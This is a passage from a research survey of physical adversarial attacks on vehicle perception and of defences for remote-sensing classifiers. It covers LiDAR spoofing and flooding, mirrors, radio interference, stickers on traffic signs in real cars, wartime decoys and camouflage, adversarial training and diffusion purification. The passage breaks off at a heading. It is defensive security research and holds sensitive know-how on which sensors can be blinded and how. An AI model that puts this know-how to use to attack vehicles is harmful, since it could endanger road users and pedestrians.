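Most early experiments used the Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR that fires in a fixed, predictable pattern. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Baidu's Apollo software detect an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Their false points covered only 8 degrees horizontally. They tested several patterns, including a false wall, but Apollo's network detected no obstacle.

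They then measured which points their laser could place, described those limits mathematically, and searched within them for patterns that could fool the network. This assumed full knowledge of the software. Ordinary optimisation succeeded about 30% of the time, and adding a broader search raised that to about 75%. The laser tests used physical hardware, but the driving effects were tested only in Apollo's simulator, where the phantom obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another from leaving a traffic light.

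A follow-up, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), increased the number of false points to about 200, still on the VLP-16. Later researchers often assumed that an attacker could arrange 200 points in any pattern on any LiDAR.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on nine LiDARs in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With an improved device, they injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16's point cloud, across more than 80 degrees. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. An attacker could therefore imitate a whole car and would no longer need to exploit a weakness in the network.

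The result did not carry over to the other sensors. The VLP-32c, another older model, fires two pulses at once. The attacker can't answer them separately, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Newer sensors have features that manufacturers added to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another:

- Timing randomisation varies the interval between shots, so the attacker can't predict the next one. The largest error this caused in a false point's distance ranged from about 5 metres on one sensor to 191 metres on another.
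- Pulse fingerprinting sends a pair of pulses for each measurement and accepts only echoes with the expected interval between them.

The table shows the results for seven of the sensors. The percentages count only points within the angle that the flooding affected.

| Sensor | Protection | Chosen pattern possible? | Points that flooding removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | Yes | 78% |
| VLP-32c | None, but fires in pairs | No | 72% |
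| Livox Horizon | Random timing | No | 80% |
| RealSense L515 | Random timing | No | 91% |
| Helios | Random timing | No | 25% |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | No | 44%, but only 28 points |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | No | 2% |

Random timing prevents an attacker from creating a phantom object but does little against flooding, because a false pulse arrives whenever the sensor fires. The Helios had a lower figure mainly because its field of view is very tall. In the central part of that field, which matters most for driving, flooding worked about as well as on the other sensors. The OS1-32 uses an unusual wavelength that the researchers' laser did not match, so its result is weak evidence of how well its timing protection works.

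Flooding also hid five real cars from an Apollo detector in all 100 frames of a test lasting more than ten seconds.

#### Effects on detectors and driving software

Sato and colleagues applied the measured errors to a recorded KITTI scene to estimate the effect on other detectors. Phantom cars fooled five detectors between 80% and 100% of the time without random timing, but the averages fell to between 16% and 34% with it.

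The success of phantom attacks also depended heavily on the detector's training data. With random timing, phantoms fooled one detector design 10% of the time on average when Baidu had trained it on Apollo's private data, but 100% of the time when it was trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made it easy to fool with a phantom but harder to blind, because a few surviving points were enough. Making a detector less sensitive to resist phantoms would therefore make it easier to blind.

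Fingerprinting had a similar trade-off. Flooding still produced about 100 false points on the XT32, because some pulses happened to have the right interval. In the models, fingerprinting reduced the success of phantom attacks by only 3% on average, but reduced the success of removal attacks by 63%.

The researchers then ran Apollo in a driving simulator, where it approached a stopped car at 40 km/h. They made ten runs for each sensor and starting distance. When simulated flooding began 18 to 20 metres before the car, Apollo crashed in every run with the VLP-16, VLP-32c or Helios. It never crashed with the XT32, although flooding could still hide a car from a detector in up to 32% of cases. Object tracking probably kept track of the car between detections.

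A more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If the sensor divides that power among $N$ pulses, each has $1/N$ of it, and the range falls to roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

of its original value. Four pulses would halve the range. Sato and colleagues therefore recommend timing randomisation as the cheaper protection, since it costs no range and poses no risk to eyes.

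### Tests on moving cars

Until 2025, physical demonstrations against moving targets had been limited to speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of about 15 metres. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) extended both limits. The paper also describes a stronger form of flooding for sensors with pulse fingerprints. The attacker concentrates pulses on the part of the scan that contains the target, which makes it possible to send many more of them, so more match the fingerprint by chance.

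When the sensors were stationary, the stronger attack removed 96% of the points in the targeted area on the XT32 and all of them on another fingerprinted sensor, the AT128. Ordinary flooding never removed more than about 20% on either. When widened to 60 degrees, the stronger attack removed fewer points, 90% on the AT128 and only 38% on the XT32. A third fingerprinted sensor, the Livox Mid-360, was vulnerable even to ordinary flooding.

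In the driving tests, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road at up to 60 km/h. The researchers attacked the LiDAR from the roadside, starting about 110 metres away, to try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. They made four runs at each of six speeds. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and the detection rates without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
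|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

The Horizon results are strong because, without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 metres. Speed made no obvious difference to the attack. The study gives a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A car that took half a second to react would travel 8 metres before braking, so even detecting the pedestrian at 25 metres would be too late.

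The AT128 results are harder to interpret because the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time between 20 and 30 metres even without an attack. If the success rate counts every frame with no detection, a rate of 50% is no better than this baseline. The attack clearly had an effect beyond 30 metres, but part of its success there came from frames in which the detector would have missed the pedestrian anyway. The researchers attribute the weaker results at close range mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses and so did not fire.

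Researchers also created a phantom wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall contained about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away, and about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. The test used the older VLP-32c LiDAR because the attack needs a predictable firing pattern.

#### Crashing into a mock car

Sato and colleagues attacked a small research vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. During a flooding attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a phantom wall and stayed there while the attack continued.

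These tests show that false light can change what a real vehicle does, and that flooding can hide a pedestrian from a LiDAR moving at 60 km/h. No single test showed both. Software drove only the slow vehicle, whose VLP-32c LiDAR had neither random pulse timing nor a pulse fingerprint. A person drove in the 60 km/h test, so the missed detections could not affect braking.

### A fingerprint with two parts

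Flooding defeats a timing fingerprint because the attacker gets many chances to match it. Suppose a random pair of false pulses has a 10% chance of showing an acceptable interval. Among 50 independent pairs, the chance that at least one matches is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99\%.$$

If each pair also had to match a second random property, again with a 10% chance, the figure would fall to $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$.

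Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, which describes a prototype LiDAR chip. For each measurement, their design varies both the interval $\Delta t$ between two pulses and the ratio $r$ of their strengths. It accepts a received pair, with interval $\Delta\hat t$ and ratio $\hat r$, only if

$$|\Delta\hat t - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r - r| \le \epsilon,$$

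where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey as long as the receiver isn't saturated.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, ordinary flooding spoiled every measurement without the new fingerprint, while 73% remained correct with it. However, the researchers scanned the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and ran the check on the recorded data afterwards rather than on the chip. They have not shown that it works in real time or tested it against the stronger flooding attack that defeated earlier fingerprints. Stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would also require another defence.

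### Mirrors and radio interference

A mirror redirects the sensor's own light, so the returning pulses can carry the right fingerprint. If the beam bounces off a mirror onto another object and returns the same way, the sensor assumes that it travelled in a straight line. The object then appears behind the mirror, at the distance

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS},$$

where $d_{LM}$ is the distance from LiDAR to mirror and $d_{MS}$ the distance from mirror to object. With a mirror 10 metres away and a wall 5 metres from the mirror, a phantom wall appears at 15 metres. A mirror can also hide an object by standing in front of it and deflecting the beam towards the sky, so that no echo returns.

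In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects outdoors with ordinary flat mirrors and a roof-mounted LiDAR. The attacker needs no knowledge of the software. On an experimental vehicle running Autoware, the false points corrupted the map of free space and caused emergency braking for nonexistent obstacles. The researchers also reproduced the effects in a driving simulator to test more situations safely.

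Attackers can interfere with a LiDAR using radio waves instead of light. Wires and circuits inside the sensor can act as unintended antennas, and a strong signal can induce false voltages in them. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used such interference on five commercial LiDARs to cause small distance errors, missing points, false points and a complete shutdown.

Some of these effects exploit the sensor's safety features. LiDARs monitor their temperature, power supply and moving parts, and may discard their measurements or switch off if they detect a fault. Interference with the monitoring circuits can imitate a fault. Jin and colleagues could shut down only two older models, from half a metre away or less, but those sensors stayed off until someone restarted them.

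Radio interference made two of the five sensors lose the whole point cloud and three lose part of it. On a campus road, the attack hid a car from a LiDAR-only detector at distances of up to 5.5 metres. When the victim's vehicle was moving at less than 10 km/h, the attack worked in 87% of frames with the attackers driving close by and 84% with them standing at the roadside. Radio interference has a far shorter range than a laser but requires much less precise aim.

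The study's evidence on fusion covers only the mildest effect, random distance errors of up to 10 centimetres. In simulated tests on KITTI, these errors left five detectors with more than 92% of their normal precision, and networks that also used a camera generally did better than those with LiDAR alone. These tests do not show how well fusion would cope with a missing car or a LiDAR that has shut down.

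### False positions

Self-driving cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are, by matching the point cloud to a map. False points can disturb the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used them to produce position errors above 4.2 metres. This is more than the width of a typical traffic lane, so such an error could place a car in the wrong lane even if it detected every object around it correctly.

Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), is designed to disrupt position estimates regardless of the shape of the surroundings. It assumes that the attacker knows the sensor's scan pattern, and according to the paper, random timing or pulse fingerprints may limit it. These features also hinder phantom-car attacks on newer sensors.

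### From test roads to traffic

None of these studies reports a test on a production self-driving car in traffic. Sato and colleagues argue that fusion with cameras and radar is far from a sufficient defence, citing their successful attack on a vehicle running Autoware. But that vehicle detected objects with LiDAR alone, so the test can't tell us how much another sensor would have helped. The frustum attack described earlier is better evidence that a correct camera image may not help, although its main tests were simulations. Attacking a car with several LiDARs might require several devices, unless only one sensor covers the relevant area.

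The moving-car tests also used a straight, flat road and a LiDAR whose height was known in advance. In traffic, other vehicles could block the light, and on hills the attacker would also have to track the sensor vertically. The researchers call their system costly but see no major technical barrier to using it on public roads. Flooding also leaves an unusual pattern of scattered points that software could recognise, which would allow the car to at least slow down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to rebuild the original scene.

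Legal and ethical limits affect researchers as well as attackers. Sato and colleagues rented a private road, kept other people away and gave protective goggles to anyone the laser might reach. A realistic test in traffic would endanger people who had not agreed to take part. Manufacturers could run more complete tests on their own cars, and may already have unpublished protections. Before presenting their results, Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies. One car manufacturer asked them to delay publication so it could investigate.

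## Evidence from cars on sale and from war

The software in cars on sale is closed, so outsiders can learn how it responds to an attack only by trying the attack on a car. Researchers have done this for traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and displays them to the driver. In war, armies have put tyres, paint and radar reflectors on or near real targets, but public accounts contain almost no measurements of how well these work.

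### Sign recognition in four cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. Two later papers also reported success, but each tested only one car model, and one did not name the model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

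All three attacks put printed stickers on a real sign to hide it from the software. The researchers designed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. This gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack, detector and function. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, in afternoon sun on the roof of a car park.

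The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unseen models. The published rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

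Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, because three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. But 84 failed runs across 28 combinations suggest that reliable attacks were rare among those tested. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all sales by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four.

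The tests covered camera functions, not full fusion systems. The researchers scored whether the car displayed the sign correctly. An attentive driver could still have seen the real sign. The tests can't show whether a self-driving car would have run the stop sign, or whether LiDAR or radar would have detected an obstacle that the camera missed.

### How a car remembers a sign

Three of the four cars keep a sign's type and location in memory until they have passed it. Wang and colleagues parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

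Because of this memory, a sticker that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in a fraction $f_j$ of the frames in stretch $j$. Wang and colleagues estimate the chances of hiding a real sign and of planting a fake one as

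$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the attacker would hide a sign about 3% of the time and plant one about 97% of the time.

The researchers applied these formulas to printed stop signs that they had filmed outdoors and tested on public detectors. The table gives the results for hiding a sign.

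| Attack | Detector | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | Known to the attacker | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | Known to the attacker | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | Known to the attacker | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three | Six unseen detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

SIB can also create fake signs, for which the estimate was 87.6% on the known detector and 64.2% on unseen ones. The researchers did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the predicted advantage is unconfirmed on those cars.

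The estimates depend heavily on how long a car needs to store a sign. The shortest display in the tests was one second, so the true time could be anything up to one second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. Their formula gives SIB about a 70% chance of hiding a stop sign from a car at 30 mph if storing takes a full second, but less than 0.1% if it takes 0.05 seconds. The formula also multiplies the success rates for each stretch, which assumes they are independent. If failures cluster, as they probably do, hiding a sign is easier than the formula suggests.

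Memory also can't explain which attacks worked on the cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only function that any attack fooled was in a car with memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and differences between the cars' detectors may matter as much.

The low speed probably also made it harder to hide the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, six times as long as at 30 mph, so its camera has many more chances to detect the sign. The same stickers might succeed more often at normal speeds.

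### Why a lack of reported attacks proves little

Both studies describe tests by researchers, not malicious attacks on cars in traffic. Attacks are hard to recognise, which weakens the absence of reports as evidence of safety. A sticker on a sign looks like vandalism, and a driver may not notice that the dashboard failed to show a speed limit. After a crash, an investigator would have to suspect an attack, recover the camera images and find the altered object before someone removed it. If each attack had a 5% chance of being recognised and reported, ten independent attacks would all go unreported about 60% of the time.

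Manufacturers and researchers may also keep known weaknesses confidential. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the maker of the vulnerable car, but their agreement with the companies prevents them from naming the four models they tested. But malicious attacks may in fact be rare, since anyone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down.

### Tyres and painted aircraft

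Wartime countermeasures are easier to find because satellites and bystanders photograph them. The table separates what the images show from claims about purpose and effect.

| Countermeasure | What images show | Purpose, and who stated it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian aircraft, from 2023 | Tyres on wings and fuselages | To confuse image recognition: a US official and outside analysts | None reported |
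| Painted silhouettes | Flat aircraft shapes at Russian bases | Decoys for camera-guided weapons: outside analysts | None reported |
| Striped Russian trucks, 2026 | Zebra and swirling patterns | To confuse AI-guided drones: Russian bloggers and outside experts | None reported |
| Radar reflectors near bridges, 2022 | Reflectors on barges and beside a bridge | Decoys for radar: outside analysts | Visible in satellite radar images, but no reported effect on a weapon |

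Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage, according to *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), an article on the defence news site The War Zone. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Some observers thought the tyres were physical protection, but the article argued that they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of targets.

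In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion of AI. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The headline presents this as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her quoted words describe only an effect on software, not how she knew what Russia intended. The public has only her statement, though she may have seen classified test results.

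It is also unclear what kind of software the tyres were meant to fool. A missile that matches images against a stored library does not have to use a neural network, while Moore was discussing models that users can retrain with newly labelled pictures. Tyres could plausibly disrupt both by hiding the wings' outline and colour.

There is no sign that anyone optimised the arrangement of the tyres, so they don't meet the definition of an adversarial perturbation. They could still work, since even random-noise patches lowered detection scores in digital tests accompanying one of the controlled patch trials.

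The painted silhouettes add false aircraft instead of hiding real ones. Airpower analyst Justin Bronk suggests in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* that they were probably meant to draw attack drones with simple cameras away from real aircraft.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with white patterns over their dark paint began to circulate online. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one with zebra-like stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both resemble the dazzle camouflage of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

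Pro-Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of Ukrainian drones. But one of them wrote that it was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

Some outside experts are more impressed. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes push trucks "out of distribution", meaning the trucks no longer resemble the images the software was trained on. This is a reasonable prediction, since networks are often less accurate on unfamiliar images. But neither Humphreys nor the bloggers had tested the drones' software on the trucks.

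The paint may also do little against other sensors. The pattern may not show up on infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, and Ukrainian drones reportedly use thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones.

#### Where the stripes could matter

People can recognise a striped truck easily, so the effect depends on when a person looks. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), however, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that the AI could identify and engage a target without an operator, but that his unit's policy was to leave the decision to a person.

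The stripes would therefore be most useful while software is searching for targets and deciding what to show the operator. Once the operator sees the truck, the stripes could be worse than dark green paint because they are much more conspicuous.

The same officer said in June 2026 that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet. This is weak evidence about the paint, because he was describing the success of his own campaign and mentioned nets and armed guards but not stripes.

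Any effect could also be temporary. Humphreys expects that retraining would require thousands of images of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the pattern. Moore had similarly argued about the tyres that the opponent keeps the advantage if it can adapt in a day and developers need six months. But Newdick notes that the stripes would be unusually distinctive to a model trained to look for them. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in the Modern Ghana article, warns that such training could also make the software flag civilian vehicles with similar markings.

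Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones poses a more direct risk to civilians. UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает* relays a Defense Express report of a Russian military truck painted blue and orange, with added parts that made it look like a civilian tipper truck. The driver wore civilian clothes. Defense Express argues that this violates international humanitarian law and endangers civilians, because drones would have difficulty telling military trucks from civilian ones.

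#### What a measurement would require

To measure the stripes' effect, researchers would have to compare how often the same software detects striped and plain trucks from the same height and distance and in the same light. Counting destroyed trucks would not be enough, because striped trucks might use different roads or have better protection.

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) shows part of what such a test would involve. It assembles photographs of military vehicles with and without camouflage, including 93 with foliage and 141 with netting. These are mostly close-up views from the ground, and the vehicles generally remain visible, so the photographs mainly test whether software can identify the type of vehicle. They do not include dazzle paint or reproduce a drone's search from the air.

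### Radar reflectors beside bridges

Radar decoys exploit the physics of the sensor, so they can work without fooling a neural network. A missile that homes in on strong echoes may steer towards a corner reflector, which could also fool a person looking at the radar image. The simulated attacks on target recognition instead used reflectors to make a classifier misidentify a vehicle.

Russia has used reflectors near at least two bridges. In summer 2022 it moored two reflector-covered barges beside the Kerch Bridge, which connects Russia with Crimea. According to Covert Shores' *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea*, the barges normally served as targets for the Black Sea Fleet and now appeared to be decoys for Ukrainian missiles.

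Reflectors also stood in a line beside the Antonivskiy Bridge in Kherson. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* reports that they created a phantom bridge in satellite radar images. This is the strongest evidence of a physical effect among the wartime cases, because photographs show the reflectors and a real satellite radar recorded their echoes. It shows that people on the ground can change a satellite's radar image, but no classifier or missile is known to have mistaken the phantom for the bridge.

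A decoy also has to work against the sensor of the weapon it targets. Covert Shores' *OSINT* points out that Ukraine's HIMARS rockets and other systems did not use radar seekers, and concludes that the reflectors were in vain. The two barges at the Kerch Bridge were gone by 10 September.

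## Defences for satellite and radar images tested by experiment

Most experiments on defending satellite and radar classifiers test either adversarial training, which makes the network harder to fool, or purification, which cleans each image before the unchanged network classifies it.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each training image:

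$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the training collection. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD usually supplies an approximate answer.

The settings of Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, show what happens in one training step. The program takes a batch of $B$ radar images and, without changing the network, runs ten PGD steps of 2/255 on each, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images:

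$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The next batch gets new perturbations, computed against the updated network, so the network can't simply memorise a fixed set of attacked images.

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary parameter update. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per update therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

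#### ARMOR and small satellites

Adversarially trained networks often have to be larger to stay accurate, which is a problem on a small satellite. Wickramasinghe and colleagues therefore shrink the network after training it. Their program removes one group of calculations at a time, prioritising groups whose removal saves a lot of hardware and has little effect on the output. It stops when accuracy under PGD has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. A short round of adversarial training then recovers some of the lost accuracy, and the program rounds most of the network's numbers to 8-bit integers. The table gives results on MSTAR.

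| Network | Version | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | Full | 97.6% | 75.7% | 1.96 MB |
| Attn-CNN | Compressed | 97.5% | 73.8% | 0.54 MB |
| AlexNet | Full | 92.3% | 75.4% | 228 MB |
| AlexNet | Compressed | 92.4% | 73.1% | 12.5 MB |
| Two-Stream | Full | 94.8% | 83.8% | 1.01 MB |
| Two-Stream | Compressed | 94.1% | 82.5% | 0.18 MB |

Compression reduced accuracy under attack by only one or two percentage points. On a chip with resources comparable to a space-grade chip's, a speed-optimised version of Attn-CNN took 3.3 milliseconds per image instead of 17.4 and still labelled 70.8% of attacked images correctly.

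The table has no normally trained networks, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training lowered accuracy. In the SMGAA experiments, a normally trained AlexNet scored 96.3% on the same split of MSTAR, four points higher than in the table, although the two groups prepared the images differently.

The results on ships are much less encouraging. Trained on only 500 images from the FUSAR-Ship collection, the full Attn-CNN labelled 54.5% of test images correctly without an attack and 42.4% under PGD. Rounding the pruned version to integers lowered its normal accuracy from 54.2% to 52.8% but raised its accuracy under PGD from 39.8% to 40.7%. The rise may be due to chance. Rounding can also spoil the gradients that PGD relies on, so it may have weakened the attack rather than strengthened the network.

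### Training on the wrong attack

Training with the formula protects a network only against changes in the set $S$. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* shows that this protection can be narrow. The researchers trained AConvNet in three ways: normally, on images with three added scatterers, and on images with PGD noise. The table gives the accuracy of each version on MSTAR.

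| Attack in the test | Normal training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on PGD noise gave almost no protection against scatterers, and training on scatterers left the network more vulnerable to PGD than having no defence. The two sets of changes hardly overlap, because a scatterer's bright spots far exceed the limit on PGD noise.

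The ARMOR networks trained only on PGD noise, so their scores may be of little use in predicting what would happen if someone placed metal beside a vehicle.

The scatterer defence faced a harder attack in the test than in training. To save time, the training attack used one starting point instead of the usual 100, and 20 steps instead of up to 90. After this training, three scatterers still fooled the network on more than half the images. The test used the same idealised scatterers as the training. The comparison does not include the brighter scatterers that fooled ordinary networks far more often, or a network trained on both kinds of attack.

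### Hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral sensor records hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, so software can identify crops, soils or roofing from the spectrum of a single pixel. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on four hyperspectral datasets, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in every band. They tested the defence against 50-step PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which tries to make a wrong class outscore the right one, and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

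| Collection | No attack | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.1% | 75.3% | 90.5% | 72.9% |
| Salinas | 87.2% | 86.4% | 86.7% | Not run |
| Houston | 92.5% | 34.2% | 83.9% | 27.5% |
| Washington | 88.1% | 77.9% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

On Houston, the network has 84% accuracy under CW but 28% under AutoAttack with the same limit, so testing with CW alone would make the network look robust.

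RSAT, an earlier variant designed for remote sensing, did worse. It first trains the network on normal images, then adds the loss on those images to the adversarial loss. On the Houston dataset, its accuracy was 95.8% without an attack but only 3.6% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra training on normal images makes the network overconfident.

Training with a single FGSM step instead of five PGD steps cut the computation to about a third, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.9% to 58.1% on Pavia and from 27.5% to 14.2% on Houston. Adversarial training changed the normal accuracy of six networks designed for hyperspectral images by less than two points in either direction on every collection.

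#### Errors that collect in one class

Average accuracy hides a pattern in the errors. On the Pavia images, many classes turned into "meadows" under attack, and bare soil contributed a disproportionate share. To see why, the researchers compared the average spectra $\mu_k$ and $\mu_l$ of pairs of classes by the angle between them,

$$\alpha_{kl} = \arccos\frac{\mu_k\cdot\mu_l}{\|\mu_k\|\,\|\mu_l\|}.$$

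A small angle means that the spectra have similar shapes. The attack reduced the average angle to the other classes from 71° to 54° for bare soil and from 65° to 50° for meadows. It mainly suppressed the visible part of the soil's spectrum, which made the soil look more like vegetation. Anyone using the software to look for fresh digging would care far more about soil being mistaken for vegetation than about the average error across classes. On two optical collections, errors were spread more evenly.

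The researchers' remedy, AT-HARL, gives more weight in training to rare classes and to classes whose spectra resemble those of other classes. It improved accuracy on the Houston dataset by 17.8 points under PGD but by only 4.0 points under AutoAttack.

The perturbations also gave the spectra a sawtooth shape, with jumps between neighbouring bands. Natural surfaces and paints mostly have smooth spectra, so the threat comes from attackers who can edit the file.

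### Rebuilding the image before classification

Purification appeals to operators because they can put it in front of a classifier they already own. Many earlier purifiers learned from examples of particular attacks. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, instead used a diffusion model, a network that learns from clean images to remove random noise step by step. Their method, UAD-RS, first adds noise to the suspect image $x'$:

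$$x_T = \sqrt{a_T}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a_T}\;n,$$

where $n$ is random Gaussian noise and $a_T$ falls as the number of steps $T$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in $T$ steps, moving the image towards what it has learned about clean scenes. The noise drowns the exact pattern of the perturbation, and the model has little reason to put that pattern back.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the scene. UAD-RS therefore tests twelve noise levels on 100 attacked images and picks the one at which the classifier's internal features for the purified images best match those for clean images. This step assumes that the operator has already collected 100 images altered in the same way, which an operator who doesn't know which images are suspect can't do. Yu and colleagues nevertheless present the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack.

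On UCM, a repeated version of FGSM cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 96% to 0%, and purification raised it to 66%. Purification also raised accuracy from 8% to 54% against Mixcut and from 4% to 49% against Mixup, two transfer attacks that don't require knowledge of the classifier. It was least effective against these two. Transferable perturbations tend to be smooth, which may help them survive the noise that purification adds.

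UAD-RS also did not always beat other defences. For ResNet-18 on AID, an older method called PSGAN was better against five of the seven attacks, by 14 points for FGSM. UAD-RS works less well on unfamiliar scenery. When the researchers trained the diffusion model on UCM and used it on AID, ResNet-18's accuracy under repeated FGSM fell from 56% to 37%.

The paper gives no accuracy for clean images after purification. This is a serious gap, because in normal use nearly every image is clean. Suppose purification lowered accuracy on clean images from 96% to 90% and raised it on attacked ones from 0 to 66%. Overall accuracy would improve only if attackers had altered more than one image in twelve. (An operator might still accept the loss if the attacked images were the important ones.)

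#### What purification can erase

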